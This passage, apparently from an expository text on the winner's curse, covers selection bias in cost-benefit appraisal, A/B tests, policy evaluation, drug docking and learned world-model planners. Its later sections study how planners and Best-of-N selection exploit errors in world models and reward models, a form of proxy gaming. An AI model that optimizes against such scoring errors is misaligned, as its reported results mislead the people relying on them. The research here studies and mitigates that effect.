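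Some governments respond to overruns by adding standard percentages, called uplifts, to early cost estimates. Britain's transport department does this, and Eliasson cites a study that found smaller overruns after uplifts were introduced. An equal uplift for every project corrects the budget without changing the ranking, so the regret stays the same. Eliasson considers the regret more serious than the budget error, because society may forgo a better project once one is locked in, even if the budget is accurate. Overruns also fell sharply in Norway after external reviewers began checking early estimates, although such checks can catch honest errors as well as deliberate ones.

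A government might instead demand a higher forecast payoff before approving a project. Eliasson and Fosgerau prove that this increases the average overstatement but also makes the approved projects better. In the normal model with τ and σ both equal to 1 and a prior mean of zero, funding the top fifth of projects gives an average true value of 0.99 and an average disappointment of 0.99. If the government funds only the top twentieth, both rise to 1.46. The added disappointment is a side effect of choosing better, so Flyvbjerg was mistaken to conclude that cost-benefit analysis with such errors is "garbage in, garbage out". In the Swedish simulations, the chosen projects were still far better on average than a random selection, even with large errors.

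### Online experiments

An online platform can isolate the effect of selection more easily than a transport ministry can. In an A/B test, a firm shows different versions of a page or product to randomly chosen users and compares the results. It measures every version in the same way, so a promoter's optimism has little effect on the results, and it can estimate the sampling error from the variation between users. If the firm tests the winner again on new users, any drop in the measured effect is mostly due to selection, unless the effect itself has changed. Hu and Tang's experiments with language-model instructions, described earlier, had this design.

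Platforms select even when a test has only one new version, because they usually launch it only if its measured effect clears a threshold. If the threshold is 1.96 standard errors and the true effect is one standard error, the average measured effect in tests that clear the threshold is 2.5 standard errors, two and a half times the true effect. If the true effect is three standard errors, that average is 3.3, only 9 percent too high. The exaggeration is therefore proportionally worst for small improvements, which make up much of the work on a mature product.

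The hybrid shrinkage model described earlier, which gives each experiment its own local factor, is meant for platforms of this kind. Its developers report that it produced more accurate estimates than other methods in an empirical evaluation. They also report that it did well in simulations, even when some of its assumptions were false.

*Valuing Winners* adds that the right correction depends on what the firm wants to know. To forecast the results of a launch, the firm has to correct for the disappointment. To learn what the best treatment is worth, it has to correct for the gap between the winning estimate and the best treatment's true value. This gap equals the disappointment minus the regret. If the firm only has to choose a treatment, only the regret matters.

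In the paper's simulations, no method was best for every aim:

- **Choosing a treatment.** The uncorrected averages gave the lowest regret, because they use all the data to find the best treatment.
- **Forecasting the winner.** When the treatments were equal or differed only modestly, cross-fitting had the least bias. It picks a winner on one part of the data, measures it on another, and then swaps the parts.
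- **Estimating the value of the best treatment.** For modest differences, the best method was the bootstrap, which resamples the data many times to estimate how far the top average overshoots. Cross-fitting was better when the treatments were equal.

When the treatments differed by 0.8 standard deviations of individual outcomes, the uncorrected average was best for all three aims. With a difference that large, the better treatment is almost always selected, so selection causes little bias to correct.

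Corrections can also make estimates less precise. A firm that picks a winner with half its users and measures it on the other half gets an unbiased estimate of that winner, but the standard error is 41 percent larger than with all the users. If the firm already has a well-tested product, the corrected estimate may be too imprecise to show whether a challenger is worth the cost of switching.

These comparisons come from simulations, some calibrated to a real testing platform. They show which corrections work under known conditions, but not how much disappointment selection causes on real platforms.

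### When a model judges its own choices

A/B tests estimate the average effect of each treatment without bias. This advantage disappears when a planner uses a predictive model to choose each person's treatment and then uses a model to estimate how well those choices will work. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) found 55 papers in *Management Science* over the past decade that reported the improvement from a data-driven policy. All but two relied on a predictive model to estimate what would have happened under choices that nobody had made.

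Many of the papers gave no justification for this. Others pointed out that their model was accurate on new data, that past treatments had been assigned at random, that the model was flexible enough to fit the truth, or that they had trained one model to choose treatments and another to evaluate the choices. Bastani and colleagues show that even when all four conditions hold, the reported improvement can still exceed the true improvement by any amount.

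Using separate models to choose and evaluate a plan is not a reliable safeguard, because both can make the same mistake. Machine-learning models usually pull their predictions toward an average where data are scarce, which keeps them from overfitting. Suppose a refugee with a rare profession would have a 40 percent chance of finding work in a well-documented city and a 20 percent chance in a city with few records. A model that pulls the second figure toward a national average of 50 percent might predict 45 percent, so the planner sends the refugee there. A second model, trained on different people, also has few records for that city and makes a similar prediction. The evaluation then shows a gain of about 5 points, although the refugee's chance of finding work is actually 20 points lower. Splitting the data removes the effect of chance errors that the two models don't share, but it doesn't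 remove this error, which comes from the estimation method they both use.

Bastani and colleagues tested for this problem in refugee placement, where several countries have used algorithms. They built artificial data that closely resembled the real setting, except that no placement policy could raise expected employment above that of random placement. A published algorithm, evaluated with its own published method, still appeared to raise employment by around 60 percent. Earlier papers had reported gains of 22 to 75 percent for real refugees. A more elaborate evaluation based on repeated resampling also gave large gains, which were stable despite being false.

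Every gain reported in the simulation is false by construction, so the simulation isolates the error but does not show that the real gains were false. After Bastani and colleagues privately shared their criticism, one of the refugee-matching teams developed an evaluation that does not rely on predicted outcomes. Bastani and colleagues say this evaluation rigorously establishes gains. The size of any overstatement in the other papers they surveyed is still unknown.

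An evaluation without a model uses only the people whose past treatment matches what the new policy would have chosen, and weights them using the probability of that treatment. With ten cities and random placement, about one refugee in ten would match. Their average outcome is an unbiased estimate if the planner learned the policy from other data, but the standard error is roughly three times as large because only a tenth of the sample is used. This is one reason researchers use models when there are many possible treatments.

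### Screening billions of molecules

Drug researchers use docking programs to calculate how well a molecule would fit a target protein. They make some of the high-scoring molecules and test them in the laboratory, and the share that works is the hit rate. *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries* (Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet, 2023) reports that the number of molecules a laboratory could readily obtain rose from 3.5 million to over 29 billion after 2016, mostly because suppliers began to offer molecules made to order. Docking scores and laboratory results are in different units, so disappointment can't be measured as the difference between them, but the hit rate shows whether searching more molecules leads to better choices.

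To isolate the effect of library size, Lyu and colleagues docked up to 1.7 billion molecules against each of three receptors, then drew random subsets of 100,000 or more molecules. The scores of the top 5,000 improved by roughly the same amount with every tenfold increase in size. The very best score improved faster, but the molecules at the very top were mostly artifacts, which scored well only because of mistakes in the calculation. In the screen of 1.3 billion molecules against the σ2 receptor, over 98 percent of the top 100 had hydrogen atoms in the wrong place. Such artifacts were almost absent among molecules ranked below the top 100,000.

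This is another case of unequal reliability, in which a small fraction of candidates have far larger errors than the rest. In a simple example from Lyu and colleagues, one molecule in 100,000 is an artifact that outranks everything else. A library of a million molecules contains ten artifacts, which take up a tenth of the top 100. A library of ten million contains enough to fill the top 100, and a library of a billion contains 10,000. The usual checks before a large screen are unlikely to detect artifacts this rare, and the kind of error also varies from one protein to the next.

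Hit rates nevertheless rose with library size in the best-documented case, the bacterial enzyme AmpC β-lactamase. The table gives the figures from Mailhot, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, and the number of molecules tested in each screen.

| Molecules in the library | Molecules tested | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99 million | 44 | 2% |
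| 1.7 billion | 1,521 | 25% |
| 13.2 billion | 241 | 37% |

The first step was probably less dramatic than it looks. The 2 percent hit rate in the first screen represents a single hit among 44 molecules, and *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025), which reported the second screen, found only a twofold improvement over the first. The two papers presumably count hits differently. The 2025 paper also found that hit rates stabilized only after several hundred tests, far more than the first screen included. A comparison for another protein also relied on a small sample. In *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands*, a library of 2.6 billion molecules gave stronger binders than one of 7 million, but the researchers tested only 34 molecules from the smaller library.

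The evidence for the second step is better. Mailhot and colleagues compared 187 tested molecules from the largest library with the 187 top-scoring tested molecules from the 1.7 billion screen. The larger library gave 27 inhibitors stronger than a fixed threshold, and the smaller one gave 11. Chance would produce a difference that large only about one time in a hundred, by direct calculation. The larger library's strongest inhibitor was also almost four times as potent as the smaller library's. The same laboratory ran both screens with the same docking program, although its experience with the enzyme may also have helped. The comparison covers only one enzyme, which is unusually well studied.

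Hit rates could rise despite the artifacts because the chemists did not simply take the highest scores. They knew that AmpC binds almost exclusively to negatively charged molecules, so they considered only those. In the largest screen, they also picked by hand from the roughly 50,000 candidates that scored above a cutoff of about one molecule in 250,000. In their experience, artifacts start to appear among the top one in a million.

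Choosing molecules from a wide band of high scores, instead of only the very top, sacrifices little. For two of the receptors that Lyu and colleagues studied, laboratory tests had shown that the hit rate rises with the score and then levels off, so the highest-scoring molecules have no clear advantage even without artifacts. In their simulations of large libraries, spreading 100 picks across the top million molecules instead of taking the top 100 cut the share of artifacts from 100 percent to between 25 and 50 percent.

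Ordinary errors remain after the artifacts are gone. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* describes docking as still "plagued by false positives". It also found that newer AI models, which predict the joint structure of a protein and a molecule, could not reliably identify the true binders in docking hit lists. Even in the largest AmpC screen, more than half of the hand-picked molecules failed.

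## What happens when AI planners search harder in a learned model?

A docking program scores an existing library of molecules, but a robot's planner usually has to create candidate plans as it searches, because the robot could carry out countless sequences of small movements. The planner evaluates these plans with a world model, which developers train on recordings of actions and their results. Given an image of the current situation and a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the situation at the end. An optimizer looks for the sequence whose predicted result is closest to an image of the goal. The robot then carries out the whole sequence, or only its first part before planning again.

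Researchers call the distance between a result and the goal the cost, so lower is better. With the signs reversed, the predicted cost corresponds to the estimate, and the cost of the situation the robot actually reaches corresponds to the true value. The disappointment is the chosen plan's real cost minus its predicted cost.

Two optimizers are common. The cross-entropy method draws a batch of random action sequences, keeps the few with the lowest predicted cost, draws the next batch around those, and repeats. Gradient search starts from one sequence and repeatedly adjusts all its actions slightly in the direction that lowers the predicted cost fastest. Unlike Best-of-N, both methods use the scores of earlier candidates to generate later ones. If an error in the world model makes one plan look good, the optimizer tends to produce more plans that look good because of the same error. The formulas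 for a fixed list of candidates are therefore only a rough guide here.

### Ninety steps of gradient search

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, measured how the disappointment changes during a search. They tested a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, using a planner that chooses intermediate goals and then the movements to reach them. They ran gradient search for up to 90 steps from 720 saved states, carried out the resulting plans in the simulator and measured how far the robot ended up from the current goal.

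This executed error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps, then was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. The predicted error kept falling, to about 6.7 at the end, and the gap between the two rose from 8.6 to 16.7. After the first 10 steps, further search lowered the predicted error but did little to improve the plans. The slight rise in executed error at the end is weak evidence that the longer search did any harm.

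Some of the intermediate goals were impossible because they lay inside walls. Liu and colleagues converted the goals to positions in the maze and examined tasks that the planner solved in some runs but not others. In the failed runs, 2.3 percent of the goals lay inside a wall, compared with 0.9 percent in the successful runs. Starting the search for movements from five times as many random sequences did not help either. The planner solved 70 percent of the tasks, compared with 72 percent before.

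In a separate test on 300 states, the researchers executed eight plans from each of three sources and compared the results with the model's predictions. They measured agreement by rank correlation, where 1 means the model put the plans in the right order and 0 means its order was uninformative.

| Source of the eight plans | Rank correlation | Best plan ranked first | Executed error of the top-ranked plan | Average gap between executed and predicted error |
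|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions from similar starting points | 0.41 | 27% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Generator trained on recordings | 0.28 | 22% | 23.0 | 1.2 |
| Results of eight gradient searches | −0.03 | 12% | 24.3 | 17.4 |

Picking at random would find the best of eight plans 12.5 percent of the time, so the model ranked its own search results no better than chance. Selection alone would cause part of this drop. In the normal model, if estimates and true values have a correlation of 0.41 across all candidates, the correlation among the winners of separate 100-candidate searches is about 0.2, because the winners' estimates are all high and differ little. The measured correlation is lower still, and the much larger gap suggests that gradient search also moves plans to where the model's errors are larger.

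Planning well requires good candidate plans as well as accurate ranking. The model ranked the recorded actions most accurately, but its top choice among them had the worst result, because the recordings matched only the robot's starting point and many led somewhere other than the goal. The generator took the goal into account, so its plans were better even before the model ranked them.

### Why comparing plans is easier than improving them

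A planner can rank two plans correctly as long as its errors on them differ by less than their true costs do. An error shared by all candidates, like the one in the developer's rent forecast, doesn't change their order. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the error is shared. They executed 128 candidate plans from each of several hundred simulated states. Depending on the model and task, 35 to 83 percent of the variance in the cost error came from a constant shared by all candidates from the same state.

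A world model can become more accurate without leading to better choices. In two of Lu and colleagues' cases, further training cut the prediction error by 23 percent. On new tests of a block-pushing task, this training closed 57 percent of the gap between choices based on predictions and choices based on true outcomes, but on a task with a cube it closed only 8 percent, which may have been chance.

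Gradient search depends on how the error changes as the actions change. Liu and colleagues write the predicted cost of a plan a as its true cost minus the model's optimism ε, so the direction in which the search moves is:

−∇C_pred(a) = −∇C_true(a) + ∇ε(a)

Here ∇ is the slope with respect to every action in the plan. Moving along the first term on the right improves the real result, while moving along the second only makes the model's prediction more optimistic. Both lower the predicted cost, so the optimizer cannot distinguish them.

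Even a tiny error can have a steep slope. Suppose the true cost falls by 1 for each unit increase in an action, and the model's error oscillates between −0.01 and 0.01 about 160 times per unit. The model would still correctly rank any two plans whose true costs differ by 0.5. But the slope of the error reaches 10, so the gradient of the predicted cost points the wrong way at almost half of all positions.

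This fits the timing in the maze. Early in a search, the planner can find large real improvements, but once it has used them up, mostly errors are left to follow. When Liu and colleagues started from the generator's plans and penalized large departures from them, two gradient steps raised the share of solved tasks from 84.0 to 94.7 percent. With twenty steps the share was 90.7 percent, but the difference between two and twenty steps is only six runs out of 150.

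### Did the search fail or the scoring?

When a planner fails, it may need more search or a better world model, and the failure alone doesn't show which. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) devised a test for this in *Search or Scoring?*. They took a short stretch of actions from a recorded demonstration, usually 30 simulator steps long, and made the situation at the end of that stretch the goal, so the recorded actions were a known solution. If the planner failed the task, they compared the predicted cost of this solution with the lowest predicted cost among the candidates the optimizer had tried.

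If the known solution has a lower predicted cost than the chosen plan, the planner would have chosen it had the optimizer found it. Jia and colleagues call this a search failure. Otherwise it is a scoring failure, because the planner would have rejected the solution even if it had been among the candidates. Regret can be zero in a search failure, since every candidate may have been poor.

The test covered two world models, DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, with the cross-entropy method as the optimizer. On PushT, where a disc has to push a T-shaped block into position, search failures made up 29 of 34 failures with DINO-WM and 23 of 28 with JEPA-WM. On Metaworld, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, every failure with either model was a scoring failure.

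To check the PushT result, the researchers executed 900 of the 9,000 candidates from each of 64 other tasks. The planner failed 20 of these tasks, and choosing the best of the 900 would have turned only three of those failures into successes. Lu and colleagues found that about half of DINO-WM's choices on PushT were wrong and would have been avoided if the planner had ranked candidates by their true outcomes. They used a stricter standard, counting a choice as wrong if it ended noticeably farther from the goal than the best candidate, even if it completed the task.

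On Metaworld, the known solution had a real cost of 0 but an average predicted cost of 0.58, while the plans the planner chose had a predicted cost of 0.32. Within a task, the cost ranked successful plans ahead of failed ones 98 percent of the time when the researchers computed it from real results, but only 25 percent of the time when they computed it from the model's predictions. That is worse than chance, as one would expect if the optimizer had selected the failed plans because the model underestimated their cost.

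Jia and colleagues explain the two kinds of failure with an error model close to the earlier one, in which the errors average zero and σ measures only the part of the error that varies between candidates. They show that the expected regret is at most 2σ√(2 ln N) for a fixed list of N candidates. This bound can be halved to σ√(2 ln N), because the earlier limit on expected disappointment also applies to regret.

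If σ is small compared with the gap between good and bad plans, the planner will seldom reject a good candidate, so a failure usually means it had none. If σ is large, the candidate with the lowest predicted cost, out of many, is usually the one with the most favorable error. In the test itself, with 9,000 candidates, a missed solution is 95 percent certain to have the lowest predicted cost only if every candidate's real cost exceeds the solution's by about ten times σ.

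The error model fits the known solution poorly. The cost is a squared distance and can't be negative, so a plan with a real cost of 0 can't look better than it is. Its error therefore can't average zero unless the learned model is exact. The cross-entropy method also adapts its candidate plans to the errors, so the researchers treat their formulas as predictions to test, not as guarantees.

### A search four times as large

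Jia and colleagues tested one prediction by giving the optimizer four times as many samples. The larger search should lower the real cost where the planner was failing to find good plans, but mostly the predicted cost where it was scoring plans wrongly.

| Tasks | World model | Solved with the standard search | Solved with four times the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT (96) | DINO-WM | 62 | 70 |
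| PushT (96) | JEPA-WM | 68 | 70 |
| Metaworld (112) | DINO-WM | 45 | 43 |
| Metaworld (112) | JEPA-WM | 27 | 34 |

On Metaworld the larger search lowered the predicted cost in 108 of the 112 tasks, but the size of that drop had almost no correlation with the change in the real cost (−0.10 and −0.02). On PushT the correlations were 0.51 for DINO-WM and 0.24 for JEPA-WM. The rise from 27 to 34 goes against the pattern but is not statistically significant. For JEPA-WM the difference between the two sets of tasks could also be due to chance, so only the DINO-WM results clearly support the prediction.

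In both Metaworld results, the forecast outcomes improved with more search while the actual outcomes stayed about the same, as happens in the normal model when most of the variation between estimates is error. Neither result shows that more search led to worse plans. Lu and colleagues found something similar with a third world model, LeWM. When they tripled the number of samples on PushT, the planner solved 89.3 percent of the tasks, compared with 89.6 percent before. With the same amount of computing, a planner that combined the scores of three separately trained copies of the model solved 92.0 percent. This was one of the better cases, and the average gain over nine planned comparisons was only half a percentage point.

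In one experiment, a longer list of candidates led to worse choices in some tasks. Jia and colleagues had the world model DINO-WM choose among increasingly large random subsets drawn from 30 recorded action sequences per Metaworld task. As the subsets grew, success fell from 42 to 32 percent in the tasks where the model ranked the sequences worst, and rose from 47 to 63 percent where it ranked them best. Part of this contrast comes from the grouping itself, because the researchers grouped the tasks by how well the model had ranked these same sequences.

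### The same task with a worse model

PushT and Metaworld differ in many ways besides the accuracy of their world models. To isolate the effect of accuracy, Jia and colleagues kept PushT and the optimizer the same and stored the world model's numbers with fewer and fewer bits, which makes its predictions coarser.

At full precision, 22 percent of DINO-WM's failures were scoring failures. The share rose to 80 percent at 6 bits and 100 percent at 3 bits. Lower precision affected JEPA-WM less: most of its failures were still search failures at 5 bits, but 73 percent were scoring failures at 4 bits. The same task can therefore produce either kind of failure, depending on the model's precision. Doubling the distance to the goal also turned half of DINO-WM's failures on PushT into scoring failures.

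### Averaging demonstrations instead of choosing among them

When a model's scores are unreliable, a planner may do better by averaging candidate plans than by choosing the one with the best score. Jia and colleagues searched a collection of demonstrations for the 30 action sequences whose starting and final hand positions best matched the task, averaged them action by action, and had the robot carry out the average. This solved 127 of 168 new Metaworld tasks. Using DINO-WM to choose among the same 30 sequences solved 84, and using JEPA-WM solved 87. A search that started from those sequences solved 92 with DINO-WM and 89 with JEPA-WM.

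Their explanation treats each recorded sequence as the ideal plan plus an offset b shared by all the sequences and a deviation of its own. In one dimension, if the cost is the squared distance from the ideal and the deviations have variance s², a sequence picked without useful information has an average cost of b² + s². The average of K sequences has an average cost of b² + s²/K, so averaging 30 sequences removes almost all of the s² term without using the model. A planner with an accurate model could do better still by picking a sequence whose deviation cancels the offset.

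Averaging fails when good plans are incompatible. In the Wall tasks, the robot has to pass through a door, and the demonstrations go through at different moments. Their average solved only 3 of 64 tasks, while a search that started from the demonstrations solved 59.

In the experiment with the coarser models, the search that started from demonstrations lost its advantage over the average as precision fell. On 96 new PushT tasks, the search solved 86 with DINO-WM at full precision, 57 at 6 bits, 44 at 5 bits and 6 at 4 bits. The average solved 53 at every precision because it doesn't use the world model. The results at 6 and 5 bits are too close to 53 to show exactly where the average overtakes the search.

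Success on Metaworld also depends on information about the goal. When Jia and colleagues matched the demonstrations by starting position only, the average solved 13 tasks instead of 127. Most of the average's lead over the search came from putting the hand in the right place, and its lead in moving the object correctly could be due to chance. Its lead over the model's own choice is better supported because it also held for moving the object.

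### Failing with a perfect model

Some planners fail even when their predictions are exactly right. Gao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *IMWM*, replaced the world model's predictions with the simulator and kept the same optimizer and budget of 9,000 evaluations per plan. On a cube-pushing task, the success rate rose only from 66.2 to 76.8 percent. On Two-Room, where the robot has to find a doorway, the success rate went from 87.7 to 85.5 percent, which is probably no real change.

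In 127 of the 139 failures with the cube and 86 of the 87 in Two-Room, the optimizer had no candidate that reached the goal in either of the two planning rounds the researchers recorded. When it did have such candidates, the cost function nearly always ranked one of them first. These planners had no prediction error and failed because none of their candidates was good enough.

Gao and colleagues also prove a limit on blind search. Suppose a plan consists of m numbers between 0 and 1, and it succeeds only if it lies within a distance r of a target that could be anywhere. If the cost doesn't indicate where the target is until a candidate succeeds, the chance of success after n tries is at most (n + 1) · c · r^m, where c is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in m dimensions. With ten numbers, a distance of 0.1 and 9,000 tries, that is less than 1 in 400,000, however accurate the world model is.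 This is a worst case, because real costs are usually lower for near misses than for plans that miss by more.

Starting the search from a similar demonstration helped where good candidates were missing. With the learned model back in place, it raised success to 88.3 percent with the cube and 98.2 percent in Two-Room. On a third task, in which an arm reaches for a target, it lowered success from 83.2 to 64.8 percent, so a demonstration can also steer the search away from good plans. Gao and colleagues limit their conclusion to the cube and Two-Room tasks, this cost function and this search budget.

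### Is every imperfect model exploitable?

Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, prove a general theorem about policies, which are rules that give the probability of each action in each situation. They call a world model exploitable if there is at least one pair of policies that it puts in the wrong order, so that the first is better in reality and the second is better in the model. The theorem assumes:

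- The numbers of situations and actions are finite, and later rewards count for less than earlier ones.
- The set of policies contains an open subset, meaning some policy together with every policy sufficiently similar to it.
- Policies differ in value, both in reality and in the model.

Then the model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as they rank in reality. This also holds if the planner considers only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones.

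The proof is based on small changes to a policy. If some change makes the policy better in reality but worse in the model, the policies before and after the change are a reversed pair. If no policy has such a change, a policy's real value and its value in the model always rise and fall together. Because both values are ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities, both must then put all policies in the same order.

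This result is weaker than the title suggests. If two orderings differ, either they reverse some pair or one of them ties a pair that the other separates. The theorem shows only that they can't differ in ties alone. The practical conclusion depends on the plausible assumption that a learned model never gets the whole order right. The reversed pair may also differ by a negligible amount, and the theorem doesn't imply that an optimizer would find it. The theorem doesn't cover a planner that chooses from a finite list of candidates, and nobody has found simple conditions that determine whether exploitation is possible for such lists.

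Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore also study larger reversals, in which reality favors one policy by more than ε and the model favors the other by more than ε. Let δ be the largest error in the model's probabilities for what happens next, over all situations and actions. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, such reversals are impossible as long as the planner's horizon is no longer than:

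H = ½ · [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

The paper calls this the safe horizon. A planner's horizon is 1/(1 − γ), where each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, so γ = 0.9 gives 10 steps. With ε = 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps if the model's largest error is 1 percent and 101 steps if it is 0.01 percent. A planner therefore needs a model about a hundred times as accurate to look ten times as far ahead.

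The formula can't be improved without further assumptions, but δ depends only on the model's worst error. If a model is right everywhere except for one action in one situation, which it gets completely wrong, then δ is 1 and the safe horizon is only two steps for ε = 1. Most learned models probably have some error of that kind, so exceeding the safe horizon is a poor predictor of how badly a planner will do.

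### Longer plans and different optimizers

*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) compared planners for a simulated robot that has to reach a series of goals without touching hazards, and measured disappointment at several horizons. Some planners drew random action sequences, while others used gradients to repeatedly solve a simplified version of the problem around the current plan. Gradients might have made the second group better at finding the model's errors.

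The planners all overestimated reward by similar amounts. The predicted reward was too high by 2.05 to 2.19 for 10-step plans, 2.20 to 2.44 for 20-step plans, and 2.41 to 2.56 for 30-step plans. Much of this overestimate probably has nothing to do with selection. Younger had trained the part of the model that estimates later rewards to lean toward the better outcomes in the data, which raises the forecast for any plan.

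The overstatement grew by about a fifth when the horizon tripled. That is far less than in the earlier example of a plan with independent errors at each stage, where the overstatement grew in proportion to the number of stages. The comparison is rough because each horizon had a separately trained world model, and differences between those models could account for some or all of the growth.

Younger also gave two sampling planners 128 times as many sequences for the 10-step plans. On the easier task, one planner's real reward rose from 0.87 to 1.15. The other's fell from 0.98 to 0.94, and the share of episodes in which it hit hazards rose from 18 to 26 percent. On the harder task, both planners earned more reward, with little change in safety. The tests were too small to show that the extra search caused the additional collisions.

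### What small simulated tasks can show

Researchers can reset a simulator to exactly the same state and run every candidate plan, including those the planner rejected. This lets them measure regret directly, which nobody can do for roads that were never built. They can also change the world model while keeping the task and the optimizer the same. Such experiments can show that a mechanism is real. The maze results, for instance, show that a search can keep finding plans with better predicted results after the actual results have stopped improving.

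We can't tell from these results how common each kind of failure is in other planners, because the mix changed with the model's precision and the distance to the goal. Jia and colleagues note that their evidence for search failures comes from two simple two-dimensional tasks, and that all but one of their world models process images with the same encoder. Their test also needs a known solution, which a planner for a new problem would not have. Even when a known solution shows a scoring failure, the optimizer may have missed another good plan that the model would have ranked first.

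Short tasks can also be too easy to test planning. In 90 simulated kitchen tasks, Jia and colleagues' planner solved 75 with one world model and 80 with another, while a robot that stood still solved 69. In standard Metaworld, by contrast, the goal was too far away for any plan of the permitted length to reach, so the researchers had to build shorter tasks before they could diagnose anything.

The increases in search were also modest, ranging from three or four times as many samples to 128 times as many, and the largest was for a robot with only two controls. None of these experiments tested a planner that writes its plans in words, or one that can run a real-world trial to check a suspicious prediction before acting on it.

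## What can a planner do besides shrinking its estimates?

Bayesian shrinkage needs a prior, and it can't reduce regret unless it changes the choice. A planner can also get a second estimate, penalize unfamiliar plans, search less, or test plans before committing to one. Some of these methods correct only the forecast, while others also change which plan the planner chooses.

### Choosing on one estimate and forecasting with another

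If a planner has two unbiased estimates of every plan, with independent errors, it can choose the plan with the highest first estimate and use that plan's second estimate as the forecast. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that this forecast is right on average. The second estimate doesn't influence the choice, so its error averages zero for whichever plan the planner chooses. The proof doesn't require a prior or normal distributions.

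The drawback is that the choice uses only half the evidence. The table compares three methods for 100 plans in the normal model, with τ and σ both equal to 1.

| Method | Forecast | True value of the chosen plan | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose on the first estimate and report it | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Choose on the first estimate, report the second | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0 |
| Choose on the average of both and report it | 3.07 | 2.05 | 1.02 |

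Getting an unbiased forecast this way lowers the true value of the chosen plan by 0.27, or 13 percent. A planner with the correct prior doesn't face this trade-off, because it can choose the plan with the highest average, multiply that average by two thirds, and forecast 2.05.

If the planner can still order new evaluations, it can choose the plan with the highest average of both estimates and then get a third estimate for that plan alone. This takes 201 evaluations instead of 200 and gives an unbiased forecast for a plan worth 2.05 on average. But the planner has to keep the winner whatever the third estimate is. If it switches to the runner-up because the third estimate is low, it is selecting again, and its forecasts will again be too high.

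When one estimate is more accurate than the other, the planner has to decide whether to use it to choose a plan or to forecast the chosen plan's value. With errors of 0.5 and 2, choosing with the accurate estimate gives a plan worth 2.24 on average, and choosing with the rough one gives 1.12. The forecast is unbiased either way, but it is less accurate when the planner uses the accurate estimate to choose.

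### Double estimators in reinforcement learning

The best-known use of two estimates is in Q-learning, a method by which a program learns from experience how much future reward to expect from each action in each situation. After every action, it moves its estimate toward the reward it received plus the highest estimate among the next available actions. That highest estimate is too high on average, and later updates carry the error back into the estimates for earlier situations. If choosing the highest estimate adds an error of 0.1 at every step and each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by 0.99, the overestimate builds up to about 10.

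In 2010 Hado van Hasselt proposed Double Q-learning, which trains two sets of estimates on different experience and uses one to pick the next action and the other to estimate its value. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) applied the idea to DQN, a neural network that learns to play Atari games. The paper also proved that overestimation can occur even when the errors aren't random. If m actions are equally good and the errors in their estimates sum to zero with a mean square of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). In two games where DQN's overestimation was extreme, its scores dropped when the overestimation began.

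Double DQN chooses actions with one network and evaluates them with an older copy of it, so the two sets of estimates share many errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that it still overestimated in all but one of 57 games. When they trained two sets of estimates that shared most of one network, overestimation fell in 42 games and the overall score rose by 31 percent. With two fully separate networks, the estimates were often too low and the score rose by only 23 percent. In a test on 11 games, giving each separate network its own data lowered the estimates further but made the scores much worse.

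### Why a second estimate is rarely independent

If the two estimates of a plan have normal errors of equal size with a correlation of ρ, the second estimate overstates the winner by ρ times as much as the first. In the example with 100 plans, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the overstatement from 1.77 to 0.89. Running the same model twice removes only the random part of its error, so any mistake in its assumptions remains.

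*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured shared errors among language models that judge which of two answers is better. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the judges provide about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten judges, built from five small open models with two kinds of prompt, had an average correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were worth only 1.4. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 1.8. These judges gave verdicts instead of numerical estimates, so the figures are only a rough guide for planners.

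Retraining a model with a different random seed does little to make its errors independent. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39. Mixing strong and weak models helped more, since their errors had a correlation of only 0.07. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 90.0 to 91.5 percent. But more independence does not guarantee better verdicts, because the three leading models from different companies reached 93.3 percent without the others.

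*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more errors in common. This limits what a planner gains from combining several scoring models. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) concludes that combining models reduces the exploitation of scoring errors but does not eliminate it, and describes several real cases in which it still occurred.

### Penalizing unfamiliar plans

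A pessimistic planner subtracts a penalty from each estimate, and the penalty is larger where the model is less reliable.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) treat unfamiliarity as a sign of unreliability. They tested Best-of-N on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with a small language model that wrote up to 512 answers per problem. When a reward model picked the answer, accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent, then fell to 71.5 percent at 512 answers.

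Their remedy, called caution, adds a second network, the predictor. When the reward model reads an answer, it produces an internal set of numbers, T, and the predictor learns to reproduce these numbers for typical answers. On an unusual answer, its prediction P tends to be further off. The adjusted score is:

adjusted score = reward-model score − λ · ‖P − T‖²

Here ‖P − T‖² is the squared distance between the prediction and the actual numbers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With caution, accuracy peaked at 82.6 percent and was 81.1 percent at 512 answers, where the gain was 9.6 points. Yu and colleagues say that accuracy kept improving with more answers, but in their table it falls 1.5 points from the peak.

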